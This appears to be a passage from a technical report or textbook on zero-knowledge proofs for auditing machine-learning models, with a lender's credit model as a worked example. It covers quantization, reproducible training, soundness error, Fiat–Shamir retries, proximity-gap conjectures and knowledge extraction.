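Deployed models mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Circuits calculate exactly, with whole numbers in a finite field, and imitating the rounding takes a lot of computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two kinds of arithmetic for one block of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, processing one token (a word or part of a word). Proving the block's main matrix multiplications took 95 seconds with whole numbers and would take an estimated 34 hours with floating-point numbers, nearly 1,300 times as long.

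Most developers therefore quantize the model, which means converting its values to whole numbers. Gold and colleagues multiply every value by a fixed scale, which must be a power of two, and round down. This changes the model slightly, and the change can determine whether a proof exists.

Suppose the lender's software stores the weights as 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. In exact arithmetic, this model makes the same decisions as before, and applicant C's score is still 0. But computers cannot store these fractions exactly in binary. In the common 32-bit format, C's score comes out at about 0.000000007, so the lender approves C and complies with the rule. The lender then quantizes with a scale of 16. Rounding down gives weights of 4, −4 and −2, so C's score becomes −2 and the model denies C. The whole-number model makes two errors, so the compliant lender has no witness.

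A lender whose model breaks the rule can also get a valid proof. In the 64-bit format, C's score is very slightly below zero, so the lender's model denies C and breaks the rule. If the circuit used a scale of 10, its weights would be 3, −2 and −1, and the lender would get a valid proof for a model that treats C differently from the one in service. The lender can avoid both problems by running the whole-number model on real applicants, if that model is accurate enough.

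Some models stay about as accurate when replaced with a whole-number version. Melissaris and colleagues built one for XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Its accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version's on every dataset they tried, including one of 30,000 credit-card clients. Language models seem to change more. *Sable* (2026) describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving the outputs of language models, which also replaces the original model with a whole-number version. On two sets of text, the whole-number model's top choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. These figures don't measure whether its answers are worse, and Anthropic did not run it on task benchmarks.

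Similar accuracy does not guarantee the same compliance result, because two models can make the same number of errors while only one of them meets a fairness rule. A lender that only just meets the rule, like the one in the example, can fail if a single decision changes.

In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider instead keeps its floating-point model, and the proof shows that the result of each operation lies within the rounding error allowed for that operation. In tests on five models, honest results passed all 1.85 million checks on matrix multiplications and all 1.96 million on other operations. These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out rare failures. Even if the checks were independent, the true failure rate for matrix multiplication checks could be up to 1.6 in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an honest provider could fail up to 1.6% of the time if each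 proof needed 10,000 such checks.

### Training runs that do not repeat

Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. If a machine that keeps only two digits adds 0.4 to 10, it gets 10.4, which rounds to 10, and adding another 0.4 gives 10 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 10.8, which rounds to 11. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads and can combine their results in a different order each time, so the same program can give slightly different answers on the same data.

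This causes little trouble when a developer proves a test result, because it can run the whole-number model once and prove that calculation. Proving training is harder because the agreed procedure must reproduce the committed weights exactly. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit carries through the rest of the run, and a developer that trained honestly may be unable to reproduce its own model. Melissaris and colleagues point out that floating-point training can also vary with the hardware and the compiler, which leaves no single record of the run for a verifier to check. They solve this by training in whole numbers from the start.

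No company trains its largest models that way. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose keeping the floating-point arithmetic and making the run repeatable bit for bit. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the procedure. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, and a separate device hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks steps and individual values at random. The developer reruns those steps from stored weights and proves that the chosen values match the hashes and obey the floating-point rounding rules.

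The proof has to recompute sampled values one by one because the usual shortcut would reject honest developers. To check a matrix product C = A·B, a verifier would normally pick a random vector r and compare A·(B·r) with C·r, which takes much less computation than multiplying the matrices again. With exact arithmetic, the two results always agree if C is correct. With floating-point numbers, the two calculations add terms in different orders and round differently, so their results can disagree even when the GPU computed C correctly.

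The team measured what repeatability costs by training a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. It added 1.6% to the time per step for short texts and 8.2% for long ones. The remaining figures are estimates for a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total added cost of training | 2–10% |
| Proving one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
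| A realistic mix of mostly small checks | about $326,000 |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | about 36 months |

"Possible" in the title is therefore a forecast. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done. The base design also leaves out two techniques that are now standard in frontier models, reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts, the second of which sends each token through only part of the network.

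Under the proposal's completeness argument, the auditor accepts an honest developer except with a tiny probability, provided the run is repeatable to the last bit. Real hardware may not meet this condition. Chips occasionally return a wrong result without any error message, and the paper cites rates of about one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have between 100 and 1,000 faults. When the developer later reruns an affected step without the fault, it gets different values from the ones it committed to. If each fault spoiled one step out of 100,000 and the auditor sampled 1,000 steps, an honest developer should expect between one and ten failures. The completeness argument would still be correct, because a run with a fault does not satisfy the relation, but the auditor would still reject the developer. Distinguishing such faults from cheating is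 another open problem.

### Losing the witness

If the lender keeps its weights but deletes ρ, it can no longer show that the weights match com, because ρ is too long to guess. It could publish a new commitment to the same weights and prove compliance for that commitment. But its old certificate refers to com, and the auditor has no proof that both commitments contain the same model.

Proofs of training need a larger witness. In Melissaris and colleagues' protocol, the witness includes the training data, the finished model, intermediate results and the randomness of every commitment. If the lender trained on a past borrower's record and later erased that record at the borrower's request, the lender could no longer prove how it trained the model. It would have to make the proof before erasing the record to avoid this conflict with privacy law.

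Large models add a storage problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 GB. Keeping a copy for each of the last 100 steps takes 81 TB, which they consider modest for a frontier company. Keeping one for every step of a 100,000-step run would take a thousand times as much. A developer can instead store occasional checkpoints, with enough information about data order, random seeds and software to replay the steps in between.

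If the developer cannot produce a value that the auditor has sampled, the auditor rejects and does not pick a replacement. An honest developer can therefore fail because of a broken disk. But if the auditor allowed replacements, a dishonest developer could claim to have lost the data for every step that might expose it.

### Tests and theorems in a credit-data audit

A paper can support a completeness claim with a theorem or with tests, which cover different things. Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, uses both. In the thesis, a bank suspects that a financial-technology company trained a credit model on the bank's stolen records. The bank publishes a commitment to its records, and the company publishes a commitment to its training data and proves that it carried out each training step correctly. The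 bank then proves whether each committed training example is among its records. The auditor sees none of the data.

According to the theorem, if everyone follows the protocol, the auditor identifies exactly the shared records with probability 1. The proof shows that each part of the protocol always accepts honest input, much as in the lender's run. For example, one check compares the committed errors with the predictions minus the correct labels. An honest company calculated its errors by that subtraction, so the check always passes.

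Sharma ran the tests on data about credit-card clients of a Taiwanese bank. The company's training set and the bank's private set each had 4,096 records, and the share of the training set that came from the bank ranged from 5% to 100%. The auditor classified every record correctly at every share, and every proof of training passed. Sharma points out that the theorem implies this, since the tests included no forged proofs.

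The theorem covers every dataset, but only for the protocol as written on paper. Sharma's tests run the actual program, so they can expose bugs in it, but only on the data Sharma tried. Neither shows whether a prover could cheat. Sharma also found and fixed a soundness flaw in which a version of the linear regression verifier never compared the errors with the labels. Tests with honest provers could not have revealed it, because honest errors would have passed the missing check anyway.

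Even the theorem applies only to companies that train in the prescribed way. Logistic regression normally uses an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, to turn a score x into a probability. The protocol replaces the sigmoid with the formula 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48. Both give about 0.73 at x = 1, but at x = 4 the sigmoid gives 0.98 and the formula gives 0.17. A company that trained its model honestly with ordinary software would therefore have different weights and could not get a proof for them.

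The timings come from smaller runs, with at most 256 training examples and 23 features. Proving one training step took about 3 seconds, and checking the proof took about half a second. Sharma extrapolates to 6 minutes per step for all 30,000 clients in the dataset, or 10 hours for 100 steps, which would be acceptable for a one-off forensic audit. The thesis also gives 256 examples as the largest training set its cryptographic setup allowed, which is hard to reconcile with the 4,096 records in the tests.

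### What an auditor can infer from a failed proof

The auditor accepts if the system satisfies the relation, the developer has the witness, and both sides follow a perfectly complete protocol. If the auditor rejects, it can conclude only that at least one of these conditions failed. The model may break the rule, or the developer may have lost ρ, used faulty software or quantized the model badly. A model that complies for the population as a whole can also fail because of an unlucky choice of test applicants. Because the proof hides the witness, the auditor has little information for finding the cause.

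How strongly a failure to get a proof points to non-compliance depends on how often compliant developers fail. Suppose 95 out of 100 lenders comply, 4% of the compliant lenders fail for technical reasons, and the other five lenders all fail. On average, there would be 8.8 failures, of which five, or 57%, come from lenders that break the rule. If technical problems affected only 0.1% of compliant lenders, the figure would be 98%.

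An auditor can narrow down why a proof failed by asking the developer to run the same software on a public model known to comply. If that fails too, the problem is in the software or the hardware. If it succeeds, the auditor can allow another attempt or inspect the secret model on the company's premises. A regulator that requires a valid proof may still refuse approval in the meantime, but its reason should be that the lender has not shown compliance, since a failed proof does not show that the lender broke the rule.

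## Soundness error and what a negligible chance of a false proof means

An auditor learns little from a failed proof, but an accepted one can be very strong evidence. How strong it is depends on the soundness error. A protocol has soundness error ε if, for every false statement X and every cheating strategy P*,

Pr[the auditor accepts X when the developer follows P*] ≤ ε.

The probability is over the random choices in the protocol, and the bound must hold for the best strategy a cheater could find. For an argument, the bound covers only strategies that are feasible to compute, so a value of ε is meaningful only with a limit on how much the developer can compute.

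A small ε doesn't protect the auditor against an under-constrained circuit, because a statement is false only if no witness satisfies the relation. If the commitment is short, some compliant model also almost certainly shares the string com with the bad one, which makes the lender's claim technically true. Knowledge soundness solves this by requiring the lender to hold the compliant model.

The soundness error also differs from the chance that an accepted proof is false, which depends on how many lenders cheat. Suppose ε is 1/97 and 5 of 100 lenders try to cheat. The auditor accepts the 95 honest lenders and, on average, 0.05 of the cheaters, so about one accepted proof in 1,800 is false. If all 100 lenders cheated, the auditor would accept about one proof on average, and any proof it accepted would be false.

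### Negligible functions and bits of security

Cryptographers usually treat ε as a function of the security parameter λ, which determines such things as the length of the hashes and the size of the field, and they require this function to be negligible. A function f is negligible if, for every constant c,

f(λ) < 1/λ^c

once λ is large enough. The function 2^−λ qualifies. For c = 3, the inequality holds from λ = 10 onwards, and for c = 10 it holds from λ = 59 onwards. The function 1/λ³ does not qualify, because it is larger than 1/λ⁴ for every λ above 1.

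| λ | 1/λ³ | 2^−λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 40 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 128 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 |

The definition uses polynomials because cryptographic theory treats a computation as feasible if its running time is polynomial in λ. A cheater who makes λ³ attempts against a soundness error of 1/λ³ succeeds about 63% of the time, however large λ is. Against an error of 2^−λ, the same number of attempts at λ = 128 succeeds with probability about 2^−107.

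An auditor can't use this definition directly, because it restricts f only for large enough λ, and a deployed system has one fixed λ. For example, a function that equals 1 up to λ = 1,000,000 and 2^−λ after that is negligible, but a system with that soundness error and λ = 128 could accept false statements every time.

Designers therefore state the security of a particular system in bits. An error of 2^−k gives k bits of security, so 20 bits means an error of about one in a million. When security depends on a hard computational problem, k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k steps. An error bound can be proved, but an attack estimate depends on the attacks found so far. The auditor also needs to know whether the figure applies to one attempt, one proof or the whole life of a service.

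### One equation for four scores

The lender's example is small enough to derive an error in full. Suppose the lender has committed to its weights w1, w2 and w0 (the constant) and to four claimed scores sA to sD. Instead of checking each score separately, the auditor draws four random numbers r1 to r4 from 0 to 96 and checks, modulo 97, that

r1·sA + r2·sB + r3·sC + r4·sD = w1·X1 + w2·X2 + w0·R.

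X1 is the sum of the applicants' x1 values, each multiplied by that applicant's random number, and X2 is the same sum for x2. R is r1 + r2 + r3 + r4. The right-hand side is in effect the score of a single blended applicant. The auditor can add commitments and multiply them by public numbers, so it can compute a commitment to the difference between the two sides. The lender only has to show that this commitment contains zero.

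If the auditor draws 5, 10, 20 and 40, the honest scores of 3, −2, 0 and −3, weighted by these numbers, add up to −125. The blended applicant has X1 = 40, X2 = 85 and R = 75, and 3·40 − 2·85 − 75 is also −125. If the lender instead claims a score of 0 for applicant D, to make the model appear to approve D, the weighted sum becomes −5. Modulo 97, −5 is 92 and −125 is 69, so the check fails.

To find the probability that a wrong list passes, write dA to dD for the differences between the claimed scores and the true ones. The check passes exactly when

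r1·dA + r2·dB + r3·dC + r4·dD = 0 modulo 97.

At least one difference is not zero. Suppose it is dD, and let r1, r2 and r3 be any numbers. Since 97 is prime, the auditor can divide by dD, and the equation holds only if

r4 = −(r1·dA + r2·dB + r3·dC) / dD.

This is one value out of 97, so a wrong list passes with probability exactly 1/97, no matter how many scores are wrong or by how much. For example, if the claimed scores are 1 too high for A and 3 too high for D, and r1 is 10, the list passes only if r4 is 29, because 10 + 3·29 = 97.

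The argument works only if the lender commits to the list before the auditor draws the random numbers. A lender that knew the numbers would be 5, 10, 20 and 40 could claim −14 for B and 0 for D. The two errors would cancel, since 10·(−12) + 40·3 = 0, and the model would appear to make no mistakes.

One chance in 97 is too high for an audit, but the auditor can repeat the check with fresh random numbers. A wrong list passes twenty independent checks with probability (1/97)^20, or about 2^−132. A larger field gives a similarly small probability with fewer checks. If the field has about 2^61 elements, a wrong list passes one check with probability about 2^−61 and two with probability about 2^−122.

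The auditor could instead draw a single number r and use 1, r, r² and r³ as the four multipliers. The sum of the differences is then a polynomial in r of degree at most 3, which can be zero for up to three values of r, so the error rises to 3/97. The same trade-off occurs at full scale. *Sable*, a system for proving the outputs of language models, combines up to seven values in one of its checks. Using powers of one random number would give that check an error of about 2^−90.3, so the system draws a separate number for each value, which lowers the error to 2^−92.9 with no measurable overhead.

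*Sable* calculates in a field of about 2^31 elements because small numbers are fast to process. It draws its random challenges from extensions of that field with about 2^124 and 2^248 elements, so it doesn't need to repeat every check many times.

However, larger challenges do not prevent every kind of cheating. Many systems check values by looking them up in a table of permitted values and counting the lookups, but 97 copies of a forbidden value count as zero in arithmetic modulo 97. One long text in *Sable* needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times the system's prime, so the system divides them into groups smaller than the prime.

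### How errors add up in the sum-check protocol

Checking a neural network means checking billions of such calculations, and many proof systems do this with the sum-check protocol. It lets a developer prove the sum of a polynomial g over all combinations of zeros and ones without the auditor adding up the terms. Peng and colleagues explain that sum-check and a protocol built on it, GKR, suit layered computations such as neural networks. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines sum-check with table lookups to prove every token of a response from two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

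The lender with the constant −2, whose model wrongly denies both C and D, illustrates how the protocol catches a false sum. If the applicants are numbered in binary, with A as 00, B as 01, C as 10 and D as 11, the polynomial g(b1, b2) = b1 is 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B. Its sum over all four is 2, but the lender claims it is 1.

In the first round, the lender should add up g over the second digit and leave the first as a variable z, which gives

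g(z, 0) + g(z, 1) = 2z.

The auditor checks that the values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to the claimed total. For 2z they add up to 2, so the lender has to send a different polynomial, such as z. The auditor accepts only polynomials of degree 1, and two different straight lines meet at most once, in this case at z = 0. The auditor then draws a random z from 0 to 96, and unless it draws 0, the lender has another false claim to prove. If it draws 5, for example, the lender has to prove that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 5, when it is really 10.

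In the second round, the correct polynomial is g(5, z), which is 5 for every z. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so the lender again has to send a different polynomial, such as 5z. The auditor draws a random z, evaluates g(5, z) and compares the result with the value of 5z. They match only if z is 1. The lender has had a 1 in 97 chance in each of the two rounds, so its total probability of success is at most 2/97. In a real audit, the auditor would not know g, and the lender would prove the final value using its commitment.

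*zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the protocol to proofs of language-model training, gives the general bound. If g has n variables and degree at most μ in each, the error is at most

μ·n / (size of the field).

A sum of about a billion terms needs 30 variables, because 2^30 is about a billion. With degree 3, the bound is 90 divided by the size of the field. This bound would be useless modulo 97, but it is about 2^−54.5 in a field of 2^61 elements and about 2^−117.5 in a field of 2^124 elements. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so the bound grows much more slowly than the computation.

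### Many proofs and many attempts

If a lender issues a proof with every decision, even a small soundness error per proof can add up. The probability that at least one of N false proofs passes is at most N times the error of each. For sixteen million false proofs (about 2^24), an error of 2^−100 per proof gives a total of at most about 2^−76. With an error of 2^−20, a lender that cheated every time could expect about 16 false proofs to pass.

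A cheating developer gets more chances with a non-interactive proof. In an interactive session, the auditor sees each failed attempt and can refuse to continue. A developer that computes its own challenges by hashing can fail unseen, because whenever the challenges are unfavourable it can change a random value in its first message and hash again.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 2^−61, as in a single check in the larger field. After 2^60 attempts, the probability of at least one success is

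1 − (1 − 2^−61)^(2^60) ≈ 1 − e^(−1/2) ≈ 39%.

If an attempt takes one hash, a cheater who can compute a trillion hashes per second would need about 13 days. An error of 2^−61 is therefore excellent for a live session but inadequate for a proof that the developer prepares alone. Two checks would reduce the error to 2^−122 and leave the same cheater with about a 2^−62 probability of success in the same time.

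Song makes this allowance explicit for a service that proves randomly chosen parts of its computations. The error over the whole life of the service must be at most 2^−40, even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts, including proofs that it abandons. At the default setting, a provider that falsifies half of the computation escapes each check with a probability of 1/2. With 105 checks the probability is 2^−105, and 2^64 attempts raise it to 2^−41, just within the limit. Song uses three groups of 105 checks, or 315 in total. If an external source supplies the randomness, Song assumes at most 2^30 attempts and accepts an error of 2^−20, and 153 checks are enough. (The design deliberately tolerates smaller amounts of falsification.)

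Retrying can be even more effective when a protocol has several rounds. Suppose the lender repeats the 1-in-97 check twenty times, sends a new message before each check and gets each challenge from a separate hash. It could vary the first message until the first check passes, which takes 97 attempts on average, then keep that message and move on to the second. Passing all twenty checks would take about 1,940 attempts instead of 2^132. The lender should therefore commit to everything first and derive all twenty challenges from one hash.

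*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) calls the general requirement state-restoration soundness. It means that a cheater should rarely succeed even if it can return to any earlier point in the conversation and get a new question.

*Sable* uses a related analysis, which bounds the chance that any single challenge lets a false proof pass. A proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 challenges, but a cheater does best by retrying the weakest one, in which a hash selects 153 positions in the committed data for checking. A false proof passes this step with probability 2^−73.4. To make retries require more computation, the developer must first solve a puzzle that takes about 2^30 hashes, roughly a billion. An honest developer solves it once, but a cheater must solve it for every attempt, so *Sable* counts the step as 103.4 bits. Against a cheater who can compute 2^60 hashes in total,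 the error is at most about 2^−43, or one in 12 trillion.

### Hashes, elliptic curves and trusted setup

These calculations assume that the lender's commitments are binding. In many systems this depends on a collision-resistant hash function, one for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. For a 256-bit hash, the general method for finding a collision takes about 2^128 steps, because a cheater can compare every output with every other. A cheater who makes 2^60 attempts has about a 2^−136 chance of finding one, far below the other errors in *Sable*'s bound.

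Other systems use elliptic curves, where multiplying a public point G by a secret number k is easy but recovering k from the result is believed to be infeasible. The best known general method on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps for a curve with 2^256 points. A large quantum computer could recover k efficiently. For the additive commitments in the lender's example, solving this problem would let the lender open com as any weights it liked, so the 1/97 calculation would no longer apply.

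Some of the systems with the shortest proofs need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the public parameters from secret random numbers and then has to delete those numbers. Anyone who keeps a copy can prove false statements, so for that person the soundness error is 1. To guard against this, many people usually contribute randomness, because the secret is safe if even one of them deletes their part.

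*PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) states such an assumption openly. In its framework, institutions such as hospitals train a shared model on their own data, and each proves that its contribution follows agreed rules. The security argument covers cheaters with limited computing power and assumes that the public parameters were generated honestly. Hospitals that distrust one another can generate the parameters together. A lender under audit should not generate them alone, because its proofs would then depend on trusting the lender itself.

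A bound can also depend on ordinary numerical conditions. *Sable*'s theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, but the proof doesn't check this. Anyone can check the weights of a public model, but if the weights are secret, the auditor has to rely on the developer it distrusts to commit to weights in that range. *Sable* suggests a separate range proof, made once per model, but doesn't implement it. Without that proof, the figure of 103.4 bits does not apply to a dishonest developer with secret weights.

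### Replacing the auditor's questions with a hash

The Fiat–Shamir step needs a stronger assumption than collision resistance. The standard security argument uses the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function that everyone can query. A real hash function is a short public program, so a computation can include it.

Researchers had long ago deliberately designed protocols that are secure with a random function but insecure with any real one. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows the same kind of failure in a standard argument based on GKR, the protocol that many machine-learning proof systems use. The failure requires a specially constructed circuit. Fenzi extends this work to R1CS, a common format for writing circuits as equations.

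Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the new cases "still highly contrived" and thinks that extending them to natural situations is a completely different matter, but concludes that the result rules out a general proof of security for Fiat–Shamir. The finding gives no reason to think that a lender could forge a proof for an ordinary circuit written by somebody else, but it does give the auditor a reason not to let the lender design the circuit alone, because the lender has a motive to construct an unusual one. An auditor who is present during the protocol can also avoid the problem by supplying the random challenges.

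### Conjectures about error-correcting codes

Hash-based proof systems avoid elliptic curves and secret setup, but many have relied on another kind of assumption. The developer can't show the auditor all its values, so it encodes them as a longer list, called a codeword. In a Reed–Solomon code, the values determine a polynomial, and the codeword lists that polynomial's values at many points. If the codeword is twice as long as the original list, the code's rate is 1/2 and any two codewords differ in more than half their positions. The auditor therefore has a good chance of detecting a list that is far from every codeword by checking a few random positions.

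The number of lookups depends on how far the developer's list must be from a codeword. If it differs from every codeword in at least a fraction δ of positions, one lookup misses the problem with probability at most 1 − δ. Systems also combine many lists at random before checking them, much as the auditor combined the four scores, so designers need to know that combining them will not hide a bad list. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes the result that ensures this, called a proximity gap. In a suitable family of combinations, either all the combined lists are close to codewords or most are far from them.

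Mathematicians have proved this for distances up to the Johnson radius, which is 1 − √R for a code of rate R. At a rate of 1/2 this is about 0.29, so each lookup misses with probability about 0.71 and contributes half a bit of security. Many designers assumed the same held almost up to 1 − R, the code's capacity. At a rate of 1/2, each lookup would contribute a whole bit. To get 100 bits, a designer needs about 200 lookups with the proven bound but only about 100 with the conjecture, which makes the proof considerably shorter.

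Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, proved that three proximity gaps conjectures are false if they extend all the way to capacity. The security analysis of several widely used methods relied on these conjectures. zkSecurity, which publishes research notes on zero-knowledge proofs, counts this paper among three that refute the capacity conjecture, along with *On Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025). The results matter in practice because several deployed systems operate in the conjectured range (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025).

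Accounts of the damage differ. The show notes of a zeroknowledge.fm podcast describe the results as slightly degrading conjectural security. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that they reduced the effective security of systems that depended on the conjectures. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, responded in December 2025 by setting a target of 128 bits and insisting on proven bounds.

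Refuting a conjecture does not by itself show how to forge a proof, and a system may be safer than anyone can prove. But a regulator should count only the proven bits of security. A system advertised as having 100 bits from 100 lookups at a rate of 1/2 has about 50 proven bits, too few to guarantee protection against a cheater who can make 2^60 attempts.

*Sable* uses the proven bound, so it needs 153 lookups; the conjecture would have allowed about half as many. Its designers know of no published theorem that covers their exact combination of techniques, so they combine several known results in their own argument. They calculate about 164 bits for the step this argument covers. The weakest step has 103.4 bits, so the overall figure would hold despite a fairly large mistake in that calculation.

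### When an assumption weakens

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered that some cryptographic methods now used on the internet are weaker than people believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies see no immediate danger to the public and say that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected.

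The companies name no algorithms and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any compliance proof depends on the affected cryptography. An auditor can prepare for such news by recording each proof's assumptions along with its number of bits. If an assumption fails, a proof that relies on it remains good evidence only if the auditor received and dated it before anyone could exploit the weakness. George and colleagues designed their framework so that users can replace the cryptographic components without changing the rules being checked. A developer that has kept its witness could then prove the same claim again with a different system.

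## Knowledge soundness and the tie between a proof and one model

A tiny soundness error protects the auditor only if the lender's statement could be false. With one of the most common kinds of commitment, the statement is true whatever model the lender has.

The additive commitments in the lender's example are usually Pedersen commitments. They use two public points on an elliptic curve, G and H:

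Commit(w; ρ) = w·G + ρ·H.

H equals k·G for some number k that nobody should know, so the commitment equals (w + k·ρ)·G. On a toy curve with 97 points and k = 5, the weight 3 with ρ = 10 gives 53·G. So do the weight 8 with ρ = 9 and the weight 0 with ρ = 30, since 5·30 = 150 leaves remainder 53 when divided by 97. Every weight from 0 to 96 has exactly one ρ that gives 53·G. A commitment to a whole model works the same way, with a separate point for each weight and a single ρ.

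An auditor who sees 53·G learns nothing about the weight, even with unlimited computing power. Allfi's page of technical notes, *Pedersen Commitment*, calls this perfect hiding. It describes the binding as only computational, because it fails if the lender can work out k. According to 0xparti's online textbook, commitment schemes typically achieve one of these two properties perfectly and the other only against parties with limited computing power.

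Now suppose a lender commits to the weights 0, 0 and −1, the model that denies everyone. The resulting string com is also a commitment to the compliant weights 3, −2 and −1, with a different ρ that the lender does not know. The statement that com is a commitment to some compliant model is therefore true, and the same statement would be true of any other string the lender could publish. Since no such statement is false, even an auditor who accepts every proof unread has a soundness error of zero.

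*The Fiat–Shamir Transformation of (Γ1, . . . , Γμ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (Attema, Fehr and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a prover who claims to know two inputs that a hash function sends to the same output. Balan and colleagues make the same point with the hash function SHA-256. There are twice as many 257-bit inputs as 256-bit outputs, so such pairs must exist, and a proof that they exist is worthless. Finding a pair, however, would break the hash function. Likewise, the auditor needs to know that the lender actually holds a compliant model matching com, and knowledge soundness guarantees this.

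### What it means for a prover to know a witness

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested the idea of a proof of knowledge, but it took some time to define well. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) objected that the commonly cited definitions were inadequate for some applications and kept misleading new researchers, and proposed a replacement.

No one can tell by inspecting an arbitrary program whether it contains the witness, because a developer could store the weights encrypted, in pieces or in a format that no one else recognizes. Cryptographers therefore define a prover's knowledge by what someone else could compute by running the prover's program. If an efficient algorithm, called the extractor, can recover the witness from any prover that convinces the auditor, the prover must have had the witness in some form.

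Wikström, in *Special Soundness Revisited*, states the definition in terms of running time. Let Δ be the probability that a prover P* convinces the auditor of the statement X. A protocol is a proof of knowledge with knowledge error κ if a single extractor works for every X and every P* with Δ above κ, and outputs a valid witness in expected time at most

poly(λ) / (Δ − κ),

where poly(λ) is some fixed polynomial in the security parameter. Suppose κ is negligible. If a prover convinces the auditor half the time, the bound is twice as high as for one that always succeeds. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the bound is a thousand times as high, but the extractor still finishes. For a prover whose chances are κ or lower, the definition guarantees nothing.

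A protocol with knowledge error κ also has a soundness error of at most κ, because an extractor cannot output a witness that doesn't exist. The converse is false. With Pedersen commitments, the auditor who accepts everything has a soundness error of zero, but a prover can convince this auditor with a blank message, and no efficient algorithm can turn a blank message into an opening of com.

### Extracting the lender's weight

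A short exchange shows how an extractor works. The lender wants to prove that it knows the number inside com_w = Commit(3; 10), which is 53·G on the toy curve. It draws a random mask, 50, and a random number to hide it, 4, and sends the auditor com_m = Commit(50; 4), which is 70·G. The auditor replies with a random challenge c from 0 to 96. The lender then answers with two numbers, both modulo 97:

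f = 50 + c·3 and s = 4 + c·10.

The auditor checks that Commit(f; s) equals com_m + c·com_w, which it can do without opening either commitment.

| Challenge c | f | s | Commit(f; s) | com_m + c·com_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 7 | 18·G | 18·G |
| 20 | 13 | 10 | 63·G | 63·G |

The auditor sees only one row of this table. The extractor gets both. It runs the lender's program until the program sends com_m, and saves the program's complete state. It sends the challenge 10 and receives 80. Then it restores the saved state, sends 20 and receives 13. The mask is 50 both times, so it cancels when the extractor subtracts one answer from the other:

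(13 − 80) / (20 − 10) = −67/10 = 30/10 = 3 modulo 97.

The same calculation with the values of s gives ρ = (10 − 7)/10, which is 10 modulo 97, because 10·10 = 100 leaves remainder 3. The extractor now has both the weight and ρ.

A lender that doesn't know an opening of com_w can prepare for one challenge. If it guesses that c will be 10, it picks any f and s and sends Commit(f; s) − 10·com_w as its first message. It passes if the auditor sends 10. If it could also answer a second challenge, anyone running its program could compute an opening from the two answers, so the lender would know one. The knowledge error is therefore 1/97, and on a real curve with about 2^256 points it is negligible. Wikström calls a protocol special-sound if two accepted answers to different challenges, after the same first message, are enough to compute the witness.

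The auditor also needs to know that the extracted numbers satisfy the rule. In the earlier check that a secret decision b is 0 or 1, the lender answered a challenge z with f = b·z + m, and the auditor tested whether u·z + v equals f·(f − z). Suppose a cheating lender commits to b = 2, a mask m of 20, u = 82 and v = 49. The lender passes at z = 5, where both sides equal 71, and at z = 6, where both equal 56. At z = 7, u·z + v is 41 but f·(f − z) is 45, so the lender fails.

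The difference between the two sides is a quadratic in z with leading coefficient b·(b − 1). Unless the quadratic is zero everywhere, at most two challenges can make it zero. An extractor for this check therefore collects three accepted answers to the same first message, which together guarantee that b is 0 or 1. The knowledge error is slightly larger as a result, at 2/97.

Extractors for hash-based systems need many more answers, because each answer reveals only the values at the positions the auditor picked. Attema and colleagues calculate that a developer who is missing one value out of n passes a check of ℓ random positions with probability 1 − ℓ/n. With 1,000 values and 10 positions, that probability is 99%. The error-correcting code in such systems lets the extractor reconstruct a missing value from the others.

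Rewinding is also unnecessary in the random-oracle model, because the developer can commit to a value only by submitting it to the hash function, and the extractor records the queries. Attema and colleagues describe this as the standard way to analyse hash-based systems.

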